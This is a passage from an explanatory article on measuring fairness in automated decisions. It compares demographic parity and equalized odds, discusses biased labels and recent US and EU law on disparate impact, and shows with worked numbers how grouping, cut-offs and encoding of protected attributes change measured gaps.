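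Biased training labels add to the problem. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones before training. This strongly affected the group's true positive rate, and it affected fairness much more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

The loss of accuracy can still be real. Two groups can have different base rates because their circumstances differ, and a lender who ignores the difference will then make more bad loans. The records alone can't show whether a difference comes from circumstances or from biased labels. Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels are biased, but they still use the recorded labels to evaluate their methods. Correcting the labels would require assumptions about who had been mislabelled, and the evaluation would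 then favour methods built on the same assumptions.

Researchers can measure the distortion directly when they introduce the label errors themselves. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this for models that outline objects in pictures. On face photographs, when label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean ones.

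## Choosing between the criteria for a particular decision

Demographic parity and equalized odds usually conflict, and enforcing either has drawbacks, so an assessor has to decide which one suits the particular decision. The choice depends mostly on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy and why the groups' outcomes differ.

### Objections to demographic parity

Demographic parity does not depend on which members of each group get the favourable decision. To match P's selection rate of .50, the lender would have to accept 200 of R's 400 applicants. It could choose 200 who would not repay and refuse all 100 who would. The demographic parity difference between P and R would then be zero, but the true positive rate would be .80 in P and zero in R.

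Dwork and colleagues made this objection in *Fairness Through Awareness*. A hostile lender could deliberately choose bad borrowers from one group, then cite their defaults as a reason to refuse the whole group. They also describe a milder version, in which a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes little care to invite the strongest ones.

Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without hostility if the lender has little data on one group. If the lender knew nothing useful about R's applicants and accepted 200 of them at random, about 50 would repay. The lender would then record a repayment rate of 25% among R's borrowers and 80% among P's, partly because it had chosen P's borrowers carefully instead of at random.

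Parity for a whole group also doesn't measure how individuals within it are treated. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who reaches equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to be interested from one group and people who are unlikely to be interested from the other.

The second main objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ, as they do for P and R. Hardt and colleagues think it is hard to call a lender discriminatory if it made no mistakes, since its decisions would match what people go on to do.

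Dwork and colleagues see a use for parity. In one of their examples, 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority. A lender shows a worse loan offer to everyone with a low credit score, which covers 90 people in the minority and 90 of the other 900. This seems fair because people with similar credit get the same offer, but a lender who disliked the minority could replace the worse offer with an openly hostile message, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else. Parity would require the message to reach equal shares of both groups. As a compromise, they propose requiring parity between groups while treating similar people similarly within each group.

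### When the outcome is missing or unreliable

Defenders of demographic parity reply that nobody can pick the qualified applicants without a reliable record of who is qualified. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity when the outcome label is untrustworthy because of flawed or biased measurement. For example, if past managers gave women lower performance ratings than they deserved, a hiring tool with equal error rates for men and women, measured against those ratings, would reproduce the managers' bias.

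Often there is no outcome label, as when a lender refuses applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Enough?* that even for accepted applicants, a lender may wait years to learn whether they repay, and that job performance may also take years to observe. An assessor can, however, check selection rates on the day of the decisions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* suggests that cases without reliable outcomes are arguably more common in practice than cases with them.

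This is a good reason to measure selection rates, but a weaker reason to require that they be equal. Anyone who requires parity assumes either that the groups' true base rates are equal or that the decision-maker should compensate for the difference. If R's lower repayment rate is a recording error, parity corrects for it. If the rate is real, parity leads to more loans that R's borrowers can't repay, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender.

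### Allowing for legitimate differences

A more moderate version of parity applies only after the assessor has allowed for differences that justify different decisions. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders call this conditional non-discrimination in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) and illustrate it with an invented university that receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men.

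| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. Some of this gap arises because most women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. To find out how much, the researchers estimate the rate that each programme would have used if it had treated both sexes alike. They take the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would accept

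- .80 × 20% + .20 × 40% = 24% of the women, and
- .20 × 20% + .80 × 40% = 36% of the men.

The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap. The remaining 10 points are unexplained and match the gap between men and women within each programme.

Closing the full 22-point gap would overcorrect. If the university accepted 30% of each sex and kept a 20-point difference between programmes, medicine would have to accept 26% of women and 14% of men. Women's acceptance rate would also be 12 points higher than men's in computer science.

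The split depends on how the assessor estimates the fair rates. One alternative is to pool all applicants to each programme, which gives 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. The explained part rises to 15.6 points and the unexplained part falls to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooled rates because medicine's low rate is partly a result of the discrimination. Most of its applicants are women, so bias against women makes the programme look more selective than it is.

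A harder problem is deciding which differences count as legitimate. In the census income data, a person's role in the household would explain much of the income gap between men and women, but only because it reveals the person's sex. Working hours are a more plausible explanation. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave this decision to the law or to experts in the field.

Even a plausible explanation can be disputed. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to graduate study, yet admissions within departments slightly favoured women. The gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Regoli and colleagues note that this clears the admissions committees of direct discrimination, but doesn't explain why women applied where they did or settle whether the university should have done something about it.

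Regoli and colleagues cite surveys of 2,157 people by Albach and Wright, in which respondents mostly judged a characteristic fair to use if they thought it made predictions more accurate. Under that standard, hardly any disparity from a neutral-looking rule would count as discrimination, because nearly every useful characteristic would be allowed.

Equalized odds allows more differences in selection rates than most forms of conditional parity. It permits any difference that the outcome itself accounts for, so the assessor doesn't have to choose a list of legitimate characteristics. However, which differences it permits then depends entirely on the outcome label.

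### Two lenders with identical statistics

Biased labels can make equalized odds appear to hold when it doesn't, as with the lender who reproduced faulty records. Hardt and colleagues prove that even with perfect labels, an assessor cannot tell from a gap in error rates whether a lender is treating people unfairly. They construct two situations with different causes but identical statistics. In both, the groups are the same size, and 88% of one group and 12% of the other would repay.

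The first lender knows each applicant's financial record and a fact that reveals their group, such as the languages spoken at home or the profession of a distant ancestor. Financial records differ between the groups only because the groups repay at different rates and people who repay have better records. The second fact helps predict repayment only by revealing the applicant's group. The most accurate score is the financial record plus a bonus for belonging to the group that repays more often. Applicants with the same record but from different groups therefore get different scores, which Hardt and colleagues compare to profiling.

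The second lender scores applicants by wealth alone, which is the most accurate score because repayment depends only on wealth. One group is richer than the other, but equally wealthy people get the same score whichever group they belong to.

Hardt and colleagues construct the two situations so that group, score and outcome are statistically related in the same way in both. They code group and outcome as +1 or −1. In the first situation, the financial record X is the outcome plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the best score is X + A, where A is the group. In the second, wealth has the same distribution within each group as X + A has in the first, and the chance of repaying at wealth w is 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), the same as at a score of w in the first.

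If each lender accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means a score above zero, both produce these rates:

| | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that repays more often | .92 | .98 | .50 |
| Group that repays less often | .08 | .50 | .02 |

Both lenders have an equalized odds difference of .48 and a demographic parity difference of .84. Any other measure based only on groups, outcomes, and scores or decisions would also be the same for both.

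The remedies differ, however. The first lender can satisfy equalized odds by dropping the bonus and using the financial record alone. The second would have to subtract points from everyone in the richer group, which would give equally wealthy applicants from the two groups different scores. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

The applicants' features alone do not show which explanation is right, because the same numbers fit both. The assessor has to know what the features mean and why they are related to repayment. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. An investigator might ask why the lender collects information about ancestry, or compare applicants from different groups with similar finances. Causal models can make such comparisons more precise, but Regoli and colleagues warn that these models rest on strong assumptions, many of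 which cannot be checked.

### What the law measures

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

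The best-known numerical test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. If the lender's decisions were hiring decisions, R's rate would fail at 38% of Q's (.225/.60), and P's would pass at 83%. The rule is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, with some room for difference. Regoli and colleagues point out that people often overlook the official caveats. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the sample is small.

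An employer whose practice fails the test can still defend it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Defending a particular qualification resembles arguing for conditional parity, while arguing that the screen predicts performance equally well for everyone is closer to equalized odds.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also uses selection rates. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates a demographic parity ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate, using groups based on sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules set the cut-off. The law sets no minimum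 ratio and does not require a comparison of error rates, so an employer could publish R's 38% without breaking the law.

The federal position on disparate impact has changed sharply since April 2025, when, according to the National Consumer Law Center, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

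The main change in lending came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose regulation on equal credit had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the bureau issued a final rule that removed the test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority. As of May, borrowers could still bring disparate impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule did not change state laws. LexBlog (2026) therefore expected the largest effects in credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

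In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised on June 9 that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, which Religion Clause (2026) quotes, hiring practices such as aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. A claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one, so a gap in selection rates alone would do very little to prove a claim.

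Former EEOC leaders dispute this reading. They reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. But the opinion has already affected federal practice. The government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, although NT Lakis notes that federal agencies must still use job-related procedures. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the agency's part of the guidelines from January 2027. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the statute, and Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates.

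An employer also takes a legal risk if it uses group membership to close a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The court required strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Separate cut-offs for each group could therefore count as disparate treatment, though they are often the easiest way to satisfy either criterion.

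European Union law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Directive 2006/54/EC, on sex discrimination at work, defines indirect discrimination as a neutral practice that puts one sex at a "particular disadvantage", unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This definition most resembles conditional parity. Regoli and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have proposed such a measure for European cases. It compares selection rates among people who share the same legitimate characteristics. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not specify which criterion to use. It lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which makes either criterion easier to calculate.

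### Questions to answer before choosing

Before choosing a criterion, an assessor should be able to answer four questions:

1. Is there a reliable record of the outcome, and does it cover the people who were refused?
2. Why do the groups' base rates differ, and may the decision-maker act on those reasons?
3. Which mistakes do the most harm, and to whom?
4. Which laws apply to the decision, and to any remedy that uses people's group?

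In a loan decision, the outcome is repayment, which is fairly objective. If the assessor has credit records that also cover refused applicants, equalized odds is a reasonable choice, and equal opportunity may be enough if the main concern is refusing people who would repay. In the running example, both criteria would show that R's repayers are the least likely to get a loan. Without those records, the assessor can compare selection rates among applicants with similar incomes and debts, and ask whether income is an acceptable reason for the remaining gap. American lenders also need to check whether the loan is for a home and which state's law applies.

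For a hiring screen, the outcome is much less reliable. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, often long afterwards, and the ratings may reflect managers' prejudices. Selection rates are therefore the better starting point, and the four-fifths rule and Local Law 144 use them. The next step is to compare candidates with the same relevant qualifications. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013) uses education as an example, but education is a legitimate explanation for a difference in selection rates only if the job requires it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, treats whether a screen measures what the job requires as the central question.

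In a medical test, the favourable decision is a referral for further examination, and the label is whether the patient has the disease. If doctors can confirm the diagnosis independently, equalized odds is usually the better fit, because sick people in every group should have the same chance of detection and healthy people the same risk of a false alarm. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in two groups, and that 20% of one group and 5% of the other have the disease. It will flag 24% of the first group and 13.5% of the second. To reach parity by flagging more people, doctors would have to refer another 105 of every 1,000 people in the second group, at least 95 of them healthy. The case for equalized odds is weaker if the label is a substitute such as past spending on care, which can make people with poor access to doctors look healthier than they are.

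## How the grouping of people changes the measured gaps

Much of the research on both measures assumes that the protected attribute has two values. Kamiran and Calders single out one group as the "deprived community" and note that one can "easily" turn an attribute with more values into a binary one by replacing all the other values with a single new one. This step can change the result a great deal. For the same lender decisions about P, Q and R, an auditor could report a demographic parity difference as low as .088 or as high as .375, and an equalized odds difference as low as .02 or as high as .30.

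| Comparison | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q and R merged | .088 | .02 |
| Q against P and R merged | .179 | .138 |
| R against P and Q merged | .304 | .229 |
| P and Q, with R dropped | .10 | .10 |
| P and R, with Q dropped | .275 | .20 |
| All three, largest distance from the overall rate | .236 | .20 |
| All three, largest rate minus smallest | .375 | .30 |

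### Merging and dropping groups

P is the largest group, so an auditor might well compare it with everyone else. That comparison hides most of the disparity, because the lender accepts Q's applicants more often than P's and R's less often, and these differences offset each other when Q and R are combined. Q and R together contain 300 people who would repay. The lender accepts 180 + 60 = 240 of them, or 80%, the same rate as in P. It accepts 90 of the 500 who would not repay, or 18%, against 20% in P. The combined figures do not show that the lender refuses 40% of the repayers in R.

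The merged group would also pass the four-fifths rule, because its selection rate of .4125 is 83% of P's. R alone would fail, because its rate is 45% of P's.

The rate for a merged group is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so it lies between them. Merging groups therefore cannot increase the difference between the largest and smallest rates, and splitting a group cannot reduce it. This holds for selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, although the weights differ. For example, Q has two thirds of the merged group's repayers but only two fifths of its non-repayers, so it has more weight in the true positive rate than in the false positive rate. An audit with nine groups will tend to report larger gaps than an audit with two, even if the decisions are the same.

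Dropping a group can hide a gap just as well. An auditor who left out R, the group least likely to get a loan, would find gaps of .10 on both measures.

Both practices are common in research. The COMPAS data put defendants in six racial categories. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked at 69 publications that used the data and could determine how 59 of them handled race. Of these, 38 dropped some defendants, 20 merged categories and one kept the data unchanged. Fifty-three ended up with two groups, most often by keeping only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Only the publication that kept the full data had separate groups for Asian or Native American defendants. The sample stops in mid-2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found that most of the habits studied had not changed.

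*FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021), which presents a method for reducing bias, uses one privileged and one unprivileged value for every protected attribute in its seven test datasets. For race in the census income data, the privileged value is "white".

Sometimes the merging happens before the auditor receives the data. American hospitals, for example, often record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) compared five clinical risk scores across 26 narrower groups, using records of 418,000 emergency department visits. The broad categories concealed differences in how well the scores worked. Differences within a broad category were often larger than differences between categories, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The study measured the performance of risk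 scores, not demographic parity, but the same averaging affects any rate.

### Comparison rules for three or more groups

An auditor who keeps all the groups separate still has to decide which to compare with which. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists three options for k groups:

- compare every pair, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons
- compare each group with everyone else, which takes k
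- compare each group with one reference group, which takes k − 1

When each group is compared with a reference group, the largest gap depends on which reference the auditor picks. The lender's largest parity gap is .275 (with R) if P is the reference, and .375 if Q is. The largest gap equals the full range of rates when the reference group has the highest or lowest rate, but a reference group in the middle can understate that range by as much as half. P is the natural choice because it is the largest group, but its rate is in the middle. The survey describes comparison with the most favoured group as typical, and that comparison avoids this problem.

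Comparing each group with everyone else is closely related to Fairlearn's option of comparing each group with the whole population. If group k makes up a share π of all applicants, then

**gap from everyone else = gap from the overall rate / (1 − π).**

For R, this is .236/(1 − .222) = .304. The gap from the overall rate is always smaller than the gap from everyone else's rate, because the overall rate includes the group's own members. The effect is strongest for large groups. P makes up 56% of the applicants, so its selection rate is only .039 from the overall rate but .088 from everyone else's. The same formula applies to true positive rates, with π as the group's share of the repayers.

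The auditor then has several gaps and usually wants one number. After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest. The survey's alternative is a sum weighted by group size. For the lender's three one-against-the-rest gaps, that gives

(1,000 × .088 + 400 × .179 + 400 × .304)/1,800 ≈ .156,

about half the largest gap, since more than half of the weight goes to P.

Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, turned the pairwise version of these proposals into three formulas: the sum, the average and the maximum of the absolute gaps over all pairs of groups. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) also gives the maximum and the average as alternative versions of the demographic parity difference, so two papers that use that name may have computed different quantities.

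The lender's pairwise gaps are .10, .275 and .375. Their sum is .75, their average is .25 and their maximum is .375. With exactly three groups, choosing between the sum, average and maximum changes only the scale of the result, because the two smaller gaps always add up to the largest. The sum is therefore twice the maximum, and the average is two thirds of the maximum.

With more groups, the maximum and average gaps can differ widely. Duong and Conrad use marketing records from a Portuguese bank in which the protected attribute is a person's job, with 12 categories and therefore 66 pairs. If a classifier selected 60% of the people in eleven categories and 20% of those in the twelfth, the maximum gap would be .40. But only 11 of the 66 pairs would involve the twelfth category, so the average would be .067, which most readers would consider a minor disparity.

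Duong and Conrad compare minimising the sum to utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total benefit, and minimising the maximum to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off group. The comparison with Rawls is loose, because the lender could cut the maximum gap without helping the worst-off group, R. It could accept fewer people in Q until Q's acceptance rate matched P's, which would lower the gap from .375 to .275.

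The largest possible gap also depends on the grouping. If all 830 of the lender's loans went to the 1,400 people in P and Q, the gap between R and everyone else would be 830/1,400 = .593, the maximum for that number of loans. If they all went to P, the gap between P and everyone else would be .83. Žliobaitė recommends dividing the measured gap by the maximum for that grouping when groups or decisions are unbalanced. R's gap is then 51% of its maximum and P's is 11%. This puts the groupings on a common scale, but it does not recover differences between groups that were merged.

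### Evaluating one model in 28 ways

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, tested how much the equalized odds difference varies when only the evaluation changes. They trained 61,440 models on American census data to predict whether people with low incomes had public health insurance, and evaluated each one in 28 ways. To compare racial groups, they either merged everyone not recorded as "White alone" into one group, or kept all nine categories separate and took the largest gap between any two. They also varied whether the test data included small racial groups, and whether they evaluated the models on everyone or only on part of the population, such as residents of Los Angeles.

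For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least .9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation had an equalized odds difference of .638 when evaluated with nine separate groups and the full test data, but exactly zero in another of its 28 evaluations.

Regrouping alone did not produce all of this variation, since the 94.51% figure also reflects the dropped groups and the restricted populations. The two smallest racial categories also made up only a third of one percent of the training data, and in a group that small a few people can push a rate to 0 or 1. Still, on the same test data, merging the eight smaller categories can only lower the measured gap or leave it unchanged, because the merged group's rate is a weighted average of the original groups' rates.

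Simson and colleagues call it "fairness hacking" when someone searches for the evaluation that makes a model look best. They suggest that developers run every plausible evaluation and publish the results, which takes little computing because the model stays the same.

### Age bands and other cut-offs

Age, income and skin tone have no ready-made groups, so the auditor has to create them. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), a study of how companies could manipulate the data they give to auditors, describes a common procedure in which the auditor splits a continuous attribute at one threshold, such as age 40, and compares the two groups.

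A single threshold works well if the selection rate rises or falls steadily with age. It can fail completely if the people at both ends fare worse than those in the middle. Suppose a lender receives these applications:

| Age | Applicants | Accepted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 30 | .30 |
| 25 to 39 | 300 | 180 | .60 |
| 40 to 59 | 300 | 180 | .60 |
| 60 and over | 100 | 30 | .30 |

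If the split is at 40, both groups have a selection rate of .525, so the demographic parity difference is zero. A split at 25 gives a difference of .257, and comparing the middle two bands with the outer two gives .30.

Regoli and colleagues point out that broad age bands can conceal a gap even if the auditor uses several of them. People under 30 might fare as well as people over 60 overall, while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. They leave open whether an auditor should divide ages at quantiles of the data or use the age groups society already recognizes. Quantiles give groups of equal size, but the boundaries move whenever the applicants change, so results from two years would refer to different age ranges.

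Researchers have not settled on a convention either. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that used the Portuguese bank data, and among them seven different combinations of data file, protected attribute and processing. The papers split age into two groups in three different ways, one of which compares people aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older.

The researchers trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across set-ups, with an average correlation of .75. Rankings by equalized odds difference had an average correlation of only .04, so knowing the fairest model under one set-up was almost no help in predicting the fairest under another. In one run, the second-fairest model under one set-up was the second-least fair under another. Rankings by demographic parity difference were more stable. The researchers attribute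 this to the fact that a selection rate uses everyone in the test data, while a true positive rate uses only the people with label 1.

This is weaker evidence about grouping than it appears, because the set-ups differed in more than their age bands. Some used job or marital status as the protected attribute, some used a different version of the data, and the researchers retrained the models each time. The paper's printed formula for the equalized odds difference also includes only true positive rates, so the unstable ranking may be a ranking by equal opportunity instead. The experiment does show that "fairest model on the bank data" means little unless a paper specifies its set-up.

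### Letting the data choose the groups

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, take a different approach to cut-offs. Instead of fixing the groups in advance, their algorithm, FairGroups, looks for the cuts that reveal the most inequality. The user chooses the number of groups. The algorithm divides the scale into small steps, tries every way of joining neighbouring steps into that many groups, and keeps the grouping with the largest value of

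**Σ πₖ(sₖ − s)²,**

where πₖ is a group's share of the population, sₖ is its selection rate and s is the overall rate. This is the variance of the selection rate between groups.

For two groups, the formula reduces to π(1 − π) times the square of the parity difference, so its value is higher when the gap is large and lower when one group contains very few people. For the lender's applicants, it gives .002 when P is compared with the rest, .006 for Q and .016 for R, so it would select the split between R and the rest.

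The researchers tested the method on face photographs, measuring skin tone as a continuous colour value. They trained a neural network to predict whether human annotators had labelled a woman "attractive". They acknowledge that this label is biased and chose it only as an illustration. The network predicted "attractive" less often for women with darker skin.

The Fitzpatrick scale, the usual way to divide skin tone, has six groups. On 84,602 photographs from the CelebA dataset, the between-group variance was .078 for the Fitzpatrick groups and .092 for six groups chosen by FairGroups. The square roots of these variances give typical distances from the overall rate of about .28 and .30, so the standard scale missed relatively little here.

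The difference was larger when the researchers divided people into four groups by both lightness and hue. The variance rose from .054 with the standard cuts to .084 with FairGroups, which is a rise in standard deviation from about .23 to .29. One of the four groups had a rate close to the overall rate under the standard cuts, but the corresponding group under FairGroups had a rate about .20 below it. An auditor using the standard cuts would have concluded that the network treated this group about as well as everyone else.

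An algorithm that searches for the most unequal grouping will almost always find more inequality than a fixed scale, and some of the excess may be chance. The researchers checked this by applying the cuts from CelebA to 26,906 photographs from another dataset. The six groups again had a higher variance than the Fitzpatrick groups (.090 against .079), so the pattern in CelebA was not just chance.

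Groups chosen this way also made a correction more effective. Shilova and colleagues adjusted the network's scores so that their distributions matched across groups, then measured the remaining dependence on skin tone with a correlation coefficient computed without groups. The coefficient fell from .126 to .095 with the Fitzpatrick groups and to .039 with FairGroups. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.2% and 78.1%, respectively. The Fitzpatrick result was probably weaker because equalising rates between broad groups does not reduce the differences within each group.

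A coefficient like this avoids the problem of cut-offs, but it measures only the strength of the dependence. An auditor who wants to know which people are worse off still has to form groups.

A data provider might also bin attributes that are not protected, for example by replacing exact incomes with four bands. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 16 people sorted by income, eight from each of two groups. If each band contains four people, the lowest has three from one group and one from the other, so a person's band partly reveals their group. Bands of six, two, four and four people would each be evenly split. This kind of binning changes what a model learns and so can change its predictions, while age bands used only in an audit affect only the measurement.

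### Combinations of attributes

An auditor can also form groups from two or more attributes at once. Kamiran and Calders's ten job applicants, whose parity gap by sex was .40, have a recorded ethnicity as well:

| | Native | Non-native | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Women accepted | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Both | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 10 |

The gap by ethnicity is 5/6 − 1/4 = .58. Between native men and non-native women it is 1.00, the largest possible. Ten people are far too few to support a conclusion about discrimination. But in a dataset of any size, the largest gap between combined groups is at least as large as the gap for sex alone or ethnicity alone, because the combined groups subdivide the single-attribute groups.

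A gap can also appear only when people are grouped by sex and race together. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and accepts 30% of Black women, 30% of white men, 70% of Black men and 70% of white women. The selection rate is then 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The parity difference is zero by sex and zero by race, but .40 across the four groups. Regoli and colleagues note that other researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party.

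Regoli and colleagues give the example of a system that treats the sexes alike and the races alike but has large disparities between Black women and white men. This disparity is impossible if the four groups are equal in size and parity is exact on both attributes. Black women and white men must then have the same rate, and any hidden gap lies between them and the other two groups, Black men and white women. An auditor who compared only Black women with white men, because that pair seemed most likely to differ, would miss the gap.

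Checking every combination becomes impractical as characteristics are added. Two sexes, six racial categories and four age bands make 48 groups and 1,128 pairs to compare. Adding disability status would double the number of groups and leave fewer people in each, so more of the measured gaps would be due to chance. New York City's Local Law 144 limits the problem by requiring combinations of only sex and race or ethnicity.

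An auditor can combine only the attributes that a dataset records. None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues surveyed included religion. Three included disability or health, but no study in the survey used those columns to define groups.

### Swapping 0 and 1

Software usually stores groups, outcomes and decisions as numbers, and the choice of which value to code as 1 is often arbitrary. The table shows the effect of reversing the codes for groups P and R. P is coded 1 before the reversal, and the signed difference is the selection rate of the group coded 1 minus that of the group coded 0.

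| | Original codes | Group codes reversed | Outcome and decision codes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed parity difference | .275 | −.275 | −.275 |
| Parity ratio, smaller rate over larger | .45 | .45 | .645 |
| Equal opportunity gap | .20 | .20 | .10 |
| Equalized odds difference | .20 | .20 | .20 |

Reversing the group codes changes only the sign of a difference, because the codes are just labels when measuring a gap. A model that takes the code as an input, however, may treat it as a quantity. A ratio with a fixed order of division becomes its reciprocal when the codes are reversed. R's rate divided by P's is .45, which is .55 away from parity, which is 1. P's rate divided by R's is 2.22, which is 1.22 away, although both ratios describe the same decisions. Žliobaitė advises against ratios partly for this reason. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* removes the ambiguity by dividing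 the smaller rate by the larger, but the appendix to *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* divides the larger by the smaller, so its ratio is never below 1.

If the outcome and decision codes are reversed, 1 stands for default and for refusal. The selection rate is then the refusal rate, which is .50 in P and .775 in R. The size of the difference stays the same, because a group that is 27.5 points less likely to be accepted is 27.5 points more likely to be refused. The ratio changes from .45 (.225/.50) to .645 (.50/.775).

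Switching from acceptance rates to refusal rates can change the ratio much more when nearly everyone receives the same decision. If a lender accepts 95% of one group and 90% of another, the difference is .05 whether it is calculated from acceptances or refusals. The ratio of acceptance rates is .95, which looks close to parity, but the ratio of refusal rates is .50 because the second group is twice as likely to be refused.

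The swap described earlier explains the last two rows. It exchanges the true positive and false positive gaps, which halves the equal opportunity gap and leaves the equalized odds difference unchanged.

Peng and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by listing the favourable outcome for every dataset they use. For COMPAS, they treat not reoffending as the favourable outcome, although the label in the data marks the people who did reoffend. The coding happens to matter little for equal opportunity on those data, because the two error-rate gaps between Black and white defendants are both about .2.

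## How encoding the attribute as a model input changes the gaps

Changing how a model receives the protected attribute can change the measured gaps, even when the groups and the method of measurement stay the same. Many standard models accept only numbers, so the developer has to convert a category such as ethnicity into numbers. The method of conversion, called the encoding, affects what the model learns. Unlike regrouping people for measurement, changing the encoding can therefore change the model's predictions.

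### Turning a category into numbers

*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with five people from the COMPAS data. Label 1 is the unfavourable value here, because it means COMPAS rated the person a medium or high risk of reoffending.

| Ethnicity | Label | One-hot | Ordinal | Target | Target, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
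| African-American | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | .70 |
| Caucasian | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | .33 | .35 |
| Caucasian | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | .33 | .35 |
| Caucasian | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | .33 | .35 |
| Hispanic | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | .20 |

One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for members and a 0 for everyone else. The model can then learn a separate adjustment for each group, but an attribute with 46 categories needs 46 columns, many of them almost all 0s.

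Ordinal encoding assigns each category a number, often in order of appearance. Numbering suits age bands but imposes a meaningless order on ethnicity. With the codes above, a linear model's adjustment for Caucasian people would have to be exactly halfway between its adjustments for the other two groups.

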